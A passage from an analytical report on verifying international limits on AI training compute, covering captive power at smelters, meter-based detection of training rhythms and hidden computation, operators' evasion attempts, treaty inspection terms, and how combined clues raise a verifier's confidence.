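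Weiqiao is unusually large, but captive power is common in Chinese industry. IHS Markit's *The End of Cheap Electricity* (2018) counted 142 GW of captive coal plants in China at the end of 2017, including almost half of Xinjiang's coal-fired capacity. The government has more power to check these plants than any outsider. SMM's *Chinese Authorities to Examine Captive Power Plants at Aluminum Smelters* describes planned inspections of at least three producers in each of six provinces. Part of the inspectors' job was to count the plants, which suggests that the authorities did not fully trust their own records.

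### What inspectors and images can add

Cooling equipment is probably the best visible sign of a data center inside a smelter. The smelting cells need to stay at about 960°C, and their waste heat leaves mainly through roof vents and exhaust ducts, so a smelter has little use for rows of chillers. At Colossus 2's ratio of chillers to cooling capacity, a 50 MW cluster would need about 30 chillers. These would be less noticeable at a chip factory or a chemical plant, where large cooling systems are normal.

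New construction can also reveal a data center. Old smelting halls are dusty and have strong magnetic fields while the cells are running, so a developer would probably put the chips in a separate or newly sealed building. A verifier with archived images could look for a new hall with its own transformers, then check whether the smelter's output fell at about the same time.

Infrared images can show whether a production line is idle. Smelting halls are often several hundred meters long, so even a satellite image with pixels 100 meters across might distinguish a working hall from a cold one. If the meter shows full load while one of the halls is cold, the verifier can raise that specific discrepancy with the host state. If the owner instead shut down a few cells in every hall, the change would probably not be visible at that resolution.

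An inspector on site could count the cells. A 500 MW smelter with a modern current of 400,000 amperes has about 270 cells and would have to shut down 27 of them to free 50 MW. Smelters routinely take cells out of service for repairs, so the inspector should compare the number of idle cells with maintenance records.

Metering the smelter's circuits separately would give a more precise answer. The smelting cells run on direct current from large rectifiers, while servers normally need an alternating-current supply at a much lower voltage. An inspector could measure the power entering the rectifiers and subtract it from the site's total to find how much power everything else uses. Fans, pumps and casting furnaces should account for most of the remainder, and the inspector can meter those circuits too. The inspector would then no longer have to estimate the smelter's efficiency, and even a 4.4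 MW cluster could stand out.

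## Can covert training hide in the electricity use of known data centers?

Data centers can hide covert training better than factories can, because their owners have ordinary reasons to buy AI chips, cooling equipment and steady power. A state could build one extra site while companies are building hundreds, or run forbidden training on chips it has already declared. Annual electricity totals are of little use for detecting either. A meter that takes several readings a second looks more promising for detecting forbidden training at a declared site, but researchers have so far tested this only on simulated data.

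### A covert site among new commercial ones

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity (*Energy demand from AI*), and 485 TWh in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). The increase of 70 TWh equals a continuous load of about 8 GW. A covert 50 MW site would account for 0.6% of that increase.

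Forecasts are uncertain by similar amounts. In April 2026 the IEA expected data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports 1,000 TWh from the IEA's outlook that November. Some of the difference may be rounding, but 50 TWh a year would power more than a hundred 50 MW sites.

The IEA's totals are also estimates rather than meter readings. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report on the November outlook, the IEA based them on shipments of AI servers. If an undeclared site bought its servers from ordinary manufacturers, the estimate would already include them, so the site would not make the total look too high.

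The IEA also used satellite images to follow the construction of 93 large AI data centers, which had reached a combined capacity of 17 GW by September 2026. They average about 180 MW each, so a 50 MW site would be small among them. The 93 sites make up only 14% of the world's 120 GW of data center capacity.

Growth provides less cover in places where few companies are building. China, the United States and the European Union have 80% of the world's capacity, and a new 50 MW load would be easier to notice in a country with only a few data centers. Growth also provides less cover against a verifier who has a list of declared addresses and can check new sites one by one. A violator who expects that check has a reason to use a declared site instead.

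### Why a site's total electricity says little about its purpose

An operator can use the same AI chips for training or for inference (running finished models), and both can keep the chips close to full power. If a 100 MW site switches from inference to training, its electricity bill, cooling equipment and grid connection may all stay the same.

At a large site, a forbidden training run can also be a tiny share of total electricity use. Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 GW at full load, so at an average load of 70% it would consume roughly 7,400 GWh a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s takes 10.5 GWh, or about 0.1% of that.

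A verifier could check whether a site's declared work explains its electricity use, but the electricity needed per task changes quickly. Enlit World, citing the IEA's analysis, reports that power consumption per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. Suppose a site answers as many questions as it did a year ago and its load hasn't changed. If each question now takes a tenth of the energy, nine-tenths of the site's electricity goes to something else, which could be forbidden training. But users could also be asking for harder tasks that need more computing.

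Baker and colleagues propose a more careful check, compute accounting. In one version, the verifier counts the hours that the chips were active and calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 100 days, a total of 24 million chip-hours, and the operator proves that the chips performed 3 × 10²⁵ declared operations. At 40% utilization, the declared work accounts for 21 million chip-hours and leaves 12% unexplained. At 50%, it accounts for 17 million and leaves 30% unexplained, enough for another 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The verifier's conclusion about whether the site could have broken a 10²⁵ FLOP limit therefore depends on the utilization it assumes. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%,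 depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

### How much hidden computing can a meter rule out?

Another version of compute accounting estimates the number of operations from the chips' power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work this method could miss if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. They divide a chip's energy use into three parts:

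total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead is the energy the chip uses whether or not it is computing. The verifier measures the total and is assumed to have confirmed the declared operations by other means, but doesn't know the other quantities. An operator can influence them through its choice of data, number format and chip settings. On an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of 25.

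Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a ratio, β (beta):

β = largest amount of hidden work the meter can't rule out ÷ declared-format capacity

The capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform at full speed over the same period, using the number format of the declared work. If β is 0.1, the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity.

Hidden work needs both energy and time on the chips. The energy has to be small enough that declared work or overhead could explain it, and the time has to be left over from the declared work. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the machine's capacity, the A100 measurements give these limits:

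energy limit = 2.14 × *h* + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 2.14 reflects uncertainty about the energy that declared operations need, and the 0.26 comes from a 41-watt uncertainty in the overhead. The time limit has a factor of 2 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit operations in the declaration. More declared work raises the energy limit but leaves less time for hidden work. The two limits meet when declared work uses 42% of capacity. In this worst case, β is 1.16, so meter readings can't rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times what the machine could perform at full speed in the declared format.

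That figure is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes every uncertain quantity favors the violator at once. Kimpson and colleagues also compared pairs of real workloads that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure would be far too large for most agreements.

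A verifier who knows more can reduce β. The last column of the table applies the A100 ratios to a site with 10,000 H100s, purely as an illustration.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the one above | β | Hidden operations possible in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |
| The chips' operating settings, and the energy the declared work uses when re-run on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
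| The hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as the AI work measured in the study | 0.071 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The chips were active throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

Even in the last row, a covert training run could use five times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, it could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

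No verifier can meet all of these conditions today. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for determining it. Without one, β stays at about 1. The fall to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the violator's work that they based on two configurations of a single layer from one language model.

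Kimpson and colleagues also measured individual chips of one type, using the energy counter built into each chip. A meter outside the building would also count the electricity used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make β larger. They have not worked out a version for a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among thousands of chips.

A meter is much better for checking that chips are switched off. If an operator only promises to leave its chips idle, *h* is zero but the energy limit is still 0.26, so the chips could secretly run at about a quarter of capacity. Cutting their power, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, prevents this. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort if other checks at a declared site leave too much doubt.

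### The rhythm of a training run

Changes in a site's load over time can help distinguish training from inference in a way that its total consumption can't. When thousands of chips train one model, they usually work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, then they all exchange results before starting the next round. Power is high while the chips compute and falls by around 30% during the exchange. The cycle repeats about once a second, so a run whose chips draw 40 MW at their peak would make the load swing by about 12 MW each time. Inference normally has no shared rhythm because users' requests start and finish at different times.

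*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every round waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency can then miss the signal. In the paper's simulations, one such test caught 98% of runs with a stable rhythm but only 59% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.1 cycles a second.

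Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Divide five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength across that range.
3. Choose one frequency from each piece so that the sequence has the highest total strength, after subtracting a penalty for every jump in frequency.
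4. Raise an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed.

A training run scores well even if its signal drifts in frequency, because the signal is strong and the drift is gradual. Random fluctuations may be strong in one piece of the data but rarely continue at a similar frequency in the next. The method caught at least 96% of simulated runs at every level of drift tested, within four percentage points of the theoretical best.

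The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method caught only 33% of runs. A meter that filters out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

Ordinary billing data can't be used for this test because a 15-minute reading averages out the rises and falls, as it does with the slower swings in Virginia. A training site and an inference site with the same average load would have identical readings. The verifier would need a dedicated meter or data from faster grid instruments, such as the synchrophasors that utilities already use to trace oscillations. Kimpson and colleagues did not test their method on synchrophasor data.

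Detection also depends on where the meter is. In most of the simulations, the training run used 90% of the site's AI power, but the method still caught every run at 20%, the lowest share tested. A 44 MW run at Colossus 2 would be less than 4% of the site's full load, so the run might not be detectable from a single meter for the whole site. Metering each building separately would help. At the Stargate site in Abilene, where Epoch AI estimates 147 MW per building, the same run would be 30% of one building's load.

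### When the operator tries to avoid detection

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who change their training schedules to disguise the rhythm. They tested eight approaches at 46 settings in total, and the tracking method detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. The strongest evasion, which they tested separately, went undetected in 73% of five-minute recordings.

Large training runs last for weeks or months, which gives the verifier many more chances to detect them. But a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence from successive recordings and raise an alarm only when it becomes very strong, which keeps the false-alarm rate for a whole run at about 0.1%. Against the strongest evasion method, this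 approach caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It did better against the other evasion methods.

The same test would miss nearly all of the remaining 13% of runs however long the verifier watched, because the evidence in those runs did not build up over time.

Evasion also makes training less efficient. In small experiments on real hardware, the strongest form needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. With the same increase, a run that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP and 100 days would take 193 days on the same chips and use 203 GWh instead of 105. The experiments used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a leading model could be quite different.

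All the detection rates come from simulated power traces. The simulated training is based on published measurements of data centers and chips, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real sites. They cite an experiment on real hardware in which a probe around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. That probe took millions of readings a second beside a single chip, so a slower meter might not work for a whole building.

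Real sites may also produce more false alarms than the simulations. Some inference jobs process large batches of data at regular intervals, and the power controller on an A100 can create a rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. A verifier would need recordings from each site, made while it was known not to be training, to recognize these ordinary rhythms.

The simulations also leave out energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely. Developers have ordinary reasons to install batteries, so finding them would not show that the operator was hiding anything. The verifier could place a meter between the batteries and the chips, where the load would still swing. A meter on the batteries would also work, because they would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the meters would have to go there too.

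The study also did not cover training that doesn't synchronize the chips or that has a rhythm outside the searched range. The verifier needs a meter that the operator can't tamper with, which normally requires the host state's consent.

### How much computing, and what kind

The energy and rhythm studies reach different results because they measure different things. The energy study estimates how much computing took place from total consumption alone, and it finds that a power meter can miss a whole machine's worth of hidden computing. The rhythm study tests whether synchronized training took place, without measuring its size, and finds that a simple meter can catch almost every training run. If an operator replaces inference with training at the same average power, the total stays the same but a rhythm appears. Secretly running more inference produces no training rhythm, however large the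 hidden workload.

The usefulness of each method depends on what the operator has declared. If the operator has declared only inference, evidence of a training rhythm gives the verifier a clear reason to investigate. If the operator may train models below a certain limit, the verifier should expect a rhythm and has to find out whether the run was larger than declared. The rhythm test can't measure the size of a run, and the energy test can put only a loose upper bound on it.

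The duration of the rhythm might still help. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which should take 29 days at 40% utilization. If the same chips secretly performed 10²⁵ FLOP, the rhythm would continue for more than nine months. Neither study tests this comparison, and it would be difficult at a site with several permitted runs, because the verifier would have to match each rhythm to its run.

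Baker and colleagues classified power-based identification of workloads as a supplementary method, too coarse to confirm compliance by itself. The simulations suggest that it can detect training more reliably than that might imply, but it is still supplementary, since an inspector can't identify the model or the number of operations from a rhythm in power use. An inspector could use it to choose which building and dates to ask about. The operator would then have to produce the code and records for that work, and the inspector could re-run parts of it on trusted chips to see whether the results match.

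## How much can a verifier conclude from all the sources together?

Several weak clues together can make a verifier far more certain about a site than any one of them could, provided the clues don't share the same errors. The number of clues a verifier can collect depends mostly on whether the host state cooperates. If it does, electricity records can support a search for sites of about 10 MW. Otherwise, the records are mainly useful for checking suspicions raised by other sources.

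### Who can get which evidence

| Who can obtain it | Evidence about power | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Published statistics, totals from connection queues, air permits, power contracts, company energy reports | Commercial satellite images, tenders, company filings |
| An intelligence service | Utility files obtained by espionage, readings from sensors near a site | Sharper infrared images, informants, intercepted messages, customs and banking records |
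| A verifier with the host state's cooperation | Meter readings with addresses, gas sales, substation recordings | Inspections, interviews, invoices |

The same record can belong in different rows in different countries. Texas publishes totals from its connection queue, while China publishes nothing comparable. A national regulator searching its own territory has a legal right to most of the records in the last row.

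Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods in a similar way. Satellites need no permission, aircraft and drones need access to the airspace, and power monitoring needs the utility's help. They point out that a state can refuse overflights, so aerial monitoring works less well against the actors most likely to run a large concealed site. For example, a reporter could fly a thermal drone beside the turbines in Southaven, but not beside a military base in a hostile country.

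Some intelligence methods are also poor at finding hidden data centers. Sensors can pick up a data center's vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions, but somebody has to place them nearby first, so Koopmanschap and Barten class them as tools for confirmation. Intercepting data traffic misses most of the traffic in a training run, which passes between chips inside the building.

### Treaty terms that would open up the records

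Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing two provisions from START, the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The parties would exchange data and promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring.

An exchange of grid data would help electricity monitoring the most, because a foreign verifier would receive records that it could otherwise get only by spying. For example, each state could report the hourly load at every substation and the address of every customer above 1 MW. A state might submit false figures, but any of them could be detected, because the state couldn't know which genuine readings the other side's intelligence service already had.

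Governments have good reason to hesitate before sharing detailed grid data, since an enemy could use it to plan attacks that cause blackouts. They might agree to report the load at each substation but not how the substations connect. A verifier could still subtract the load of declared sites from each substation's total and ask about any large remainder.

Under START I, signed in 1991, each side promised not to use concealment that impeded the other's satellites and similar means of verification. If an AI agreement had the same clause, covering cooling equipment just to block the view from above would violate it, whatever the building contained. Ordinary covers, such as the buildings around many substations in China and the Emirates, would cause disputes. States could avoid some of them by declaring covered equipment in advance.

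Neither term would let anyone look inside a building. For that, Wasil and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which one member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments find it politically difficult to use. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers. A similar right would suit grid evidence, which may identify only the area around a substation rather than one building. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a host state's refusal of an inspection as a violation.

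Any exchange would need to protect private and commercial records. Hourly readings can reveal when a family is at home or how much a factory produces. A 1 MW threshold would leave out homes. For businesses, the host state could replace names with codes, and the verifier could ask for a name only when it couldn't explain a load. Delaying the data would also protect trade secrets, but with a three-month delay, a 100-day training run would be nearly finished before the verifier saw its first reading. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can also concentrate information and power, and would limit it to large-scale computing.

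A state can withdraw access it has granted. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia later refused to resume them. A verifier should therefore keep collecting satellite images and other evidence that doesn't depend on such access.

### What can a verifier detect at each size?

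Koopmanschap and Barten judge how well each method works at four cluster sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. They do this separately for sites that nobody is trying to hide and sites whose owners are actively concealing them.

| Method | Concealed? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Breaks down | Breaks down |
| Satellites | Yes | Partly works | Breaks down | Breaks down | Breaks down |
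| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Breaks down |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | Partly works | Breaks down | Breaks down | Breaks down |
| Power monitoring | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Breaks down |
| Power monitoring | Yes | Partly works | Breaks down | Breaks down | Breaks down |

Overall, they consider sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, but they can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Documents and informants also become less useful as sites shrink, because a smaller site employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

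The 10,000 figure depends on Joshua Clymer's classifier, the satellite-image program mentioned earlier. In its sample, the classifier missed only the four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range, which includes the 4.4 MW load of a 10²⁵ FLOP run on H100s. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

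A verifier who searched a whole country would also need to know the false-alarm rate. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI's catalog, but their 15% coverage figure is based on an earlier total, smaller than their 20.2 million chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The same 2.5 million would be about 12% of 20.2 million. Epoch AI now estimates coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

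None of these percentages measures how often hidden sites are detected. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly covers those that opened in 2024 or later, so a site can be missing because Epoch AI chose not to include it. Most of the sites it did include were never secret.

One of Epoch AI's Chinese entries, *Huawei Horinger*, falls within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten consider doubtful. Epoch AI used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and Huawei's own disclosures to estimate that this data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders can therefore measure a site of this size in China without inspecting it, at least when the owner has disclosed something about it. Not knowing which chips a site uses adds further error. A verifier who knew only the power and assumed 1.22 kW per H100 would have estimated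 139,000 H100-equivalents, about 70% above Epoch AI's estimate.

Records of chip ownership cover more of the world's stock but don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, though it has no definitive breakdown of that last group, according to its *FAQ*. Even the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for could fill ten sites of 100,000 chips or a hundred of 10,000.

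Koopmanschap and Barten write that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. They describe the effect of concealment as under-investigated and highly uncertain. Their analysis also leaves out legal obstacles, commercial obstacles and objections based on sovereignty, any of which might stop a verifier before technical limits do.

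### Combining clues

Suppose a country has 2,000 customers with a flat load of about 10 MW, and one of them is a covert AI site. The verifier has several tests, such as examining the cooling equipment or comparing a factory's output with its electricity use. Each test catches a covert site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sites. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly certainty grows as the verifier combines tests.

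The first test flags about 100 ordinary sites and probably the covert one, so each flagged site has about a 1% chance of being covert. If the verifier applies a second test to the flagged sites, only about five ordinary ones test positive again, and a site that tests positive both times has a 14% chance of being covert. A third positive result raises that chance to 75%.

The general rule uses odds, the chance that a site is covert divided by the chance that it is not:

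new odds = old odds × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) = old odds × 18

The odds start at 1 to 1,999. Three positive results multiply them by 18 three times, to 5,832 to 1,999, or about 75%.

The starting odds depend on how many ordinary sites resemble the covert one. The next table keeps the same tests and varies the number of candidates. The sizes in the first column are only a rough guide to where such numbers might occur.

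| Flat loads, one of them covert | After one positive | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (for example, at 100 MW) | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| 2,000 (10 MW) | 1% | 14% | 75% |
| 20,000 (1 MW) | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |

All of these figures assume that a covert site exists. If the verifier thinks there is only a 50% chance that one does, three positive results among 2,000 candidates give a probability of 59% instead of 75%.

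Requiring a positive result on all three tests also makes the verifier more likely to miss a covert site, which tests positive on all three only 73% of the time. If the verifier instead investigates every site that tests positive on at least two, it will catch the covert one 97% of the time, but it will also have to investigate about 15 ordinary sites.

### When the clues share an error

The calculation works only if the tests' errors are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite and power monitoring independent channels, and the instruments do fail for different reasons, since clouds can block a satellite but not a meter. But their false alarms often have the same cause. A cryptocurrency mine has a flat load, large cooling equipment and a warm roof because its computers run all day. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature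 range all day, but a mine would probably do that too.

Suppose 50 of the 1,999 ordinary sites in the example are mines that test positive every time. The other false alarms are random, and each test still flags 5% of ordinary sites overall. After three positive results, the chance that a site is covert is 1.4%, not 75%. The second and third tests remove nearly all the other false leads but leave the 50 mines. A reliable register of mines would help much more here than another sensor, because the verifier could exclude the mines, and three positive results would then raise the chance to about 96%.

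Different tests can also miss a site for the same reason. If a data center gets its power from a factory's own plant, neither the connection queue nor the utility's meter readings will show it as a separate customer, so checking both gives the verifier little more assurance than checking one.

Who supplies the data also matters. If the host state supplies the meter readings, factory output figures and customs records, a single order to falsify them could corrupt all three. A verifier can conclude more from an infrared image, a neighboring country's trade records and a former employee's account, because no single organization controls them all. Even then, the verifier should ask whether the employee read about the site in the same news report that led the analyst to buy the image.

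### What false leads cost

A single test in the example leaves about 100 ordinary sites to check. A national team visiting five a week would need 20 weeks. A foreign verifier with a quota like New START's 18 inspections a year would need more than five years. The two-out-of-three rule leaves about 15 sites, which would fit within one year's quota.

A training run may finish before inspectors arrive. A 10 MW cluster of H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 44 days. A verifier should therefore begin with checks that need no visit, such as archived satellite images, factory registers and a written request for an explanation, and then inspect only the sites that remain unexplained.

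Money is a smaller obstacle. If an inspection cost $200,000, visiting 100 sites would cost $20 million, while a single 10 MW AI data center costs about $300 million by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. The political consequences may be a bigger problem. Inspectors who enter 100 factories and find nothing will have seen a lot of confidential equipment, and the host state may accuse them of industrial espionage. After enough false alarms, that state may also find it easier to refuse an inspection of a site that does contain hidden compute.

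### Search, confirmation or neither?

Researchers disagree about what electricity data is good for. The draft treaty on superintelligence expects it to help find large sites. The numbers support this for sites of 100 MW or more, which have few look-alikes and usually need a substation or a power plant that satellites can see. The numbers also support it for 10 MW sites if the regulator has meter readings and good registers. At 1 MW, a search would produce far more false leads than any inspectorate could handle.

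*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would instead have intelligence agencies start by identifying the individuals and organizations likely to do forbidden research. It argues against a physical search because data centers and chips are the only part of such research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. This argument is weaker for large sites, because the paper is about bans on research, which can involve much smaller clusters than a large training run. Baker and colleagues also rely heavily on people to find hidden clusters. The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite images as one complementary layer of verification.

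Electricity data is more useful for confirming a lead than for searching among anonymous customers. Suppose an informant names a building, and the verifier thinks there is a one in ten chance that the informant is right. With the same tests as before, one positive result raises the chance to 67%, and two raise it to 97%. Among 2,000 anonymous customers, the same results gave 1% and 14%. A negative result lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%, but the verifier can trust a low meter reading only after checking that the building doesn't generate its own power.

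Scher and Thiergart are the most skeptical. They object that a determined state would split its chips among clusters too small to stand out. This is a serious problem for a foreign verifier who can't see the utility's records, but less serious for one who can.

However, splitting a project gives a verifier more chances to detect it, because finding any one of the sites exposes the violation. If a verifier had a 5% chance of finding each of twenty sites, and the chances were independent, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. That chance would be lower if all twenty were hidden in the same way, since a method that hid one would probably hide the rest.

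Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking, the method that Scher and Thiergart prefer, to remain workable as the limits on computing fall. If it succeeds, no new chips can reach hidden sites after a state joins the agreement, so a verifier needs to search for those sites only when the state joins. But tracking new chips can't locate those sold before the agreement, so the verifier still needs some way to find existing sites.

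The table below gives a rough judgment of which position holds for a site that needs to be found or checked.

| Site | Public evidence only | With intelligence sources | With the host state's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 MW | Little use | May support a strong lead | Confirms a lead |
| About 10 MW | May support a lead | Confirms a lead | Can support a search, given good registers |
| 100 MW or more | Can find many newly built sites | Can support a search, except inside large factories and existing power plants | Can support a search, including of factories if inspectors can meter their circuits |

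Much of the disagreement persists because nobody has measured how often a search would succeed. Wasil and colleagues propose exercises in which one team plans how to evade detection and another works out how to catch it. A government could go further and run a field trial, giving a search team satellite images and anonymized meter readings for a region and asking it to find the data centers. Officials who knew the answers could then count the hits and false leads for each size of data center, and replace the invented 90% and 5% with measured figures. They would still learn little about sites whose owners are trying to hide them, unless some of the data centers in the trial agreed to try to hide.
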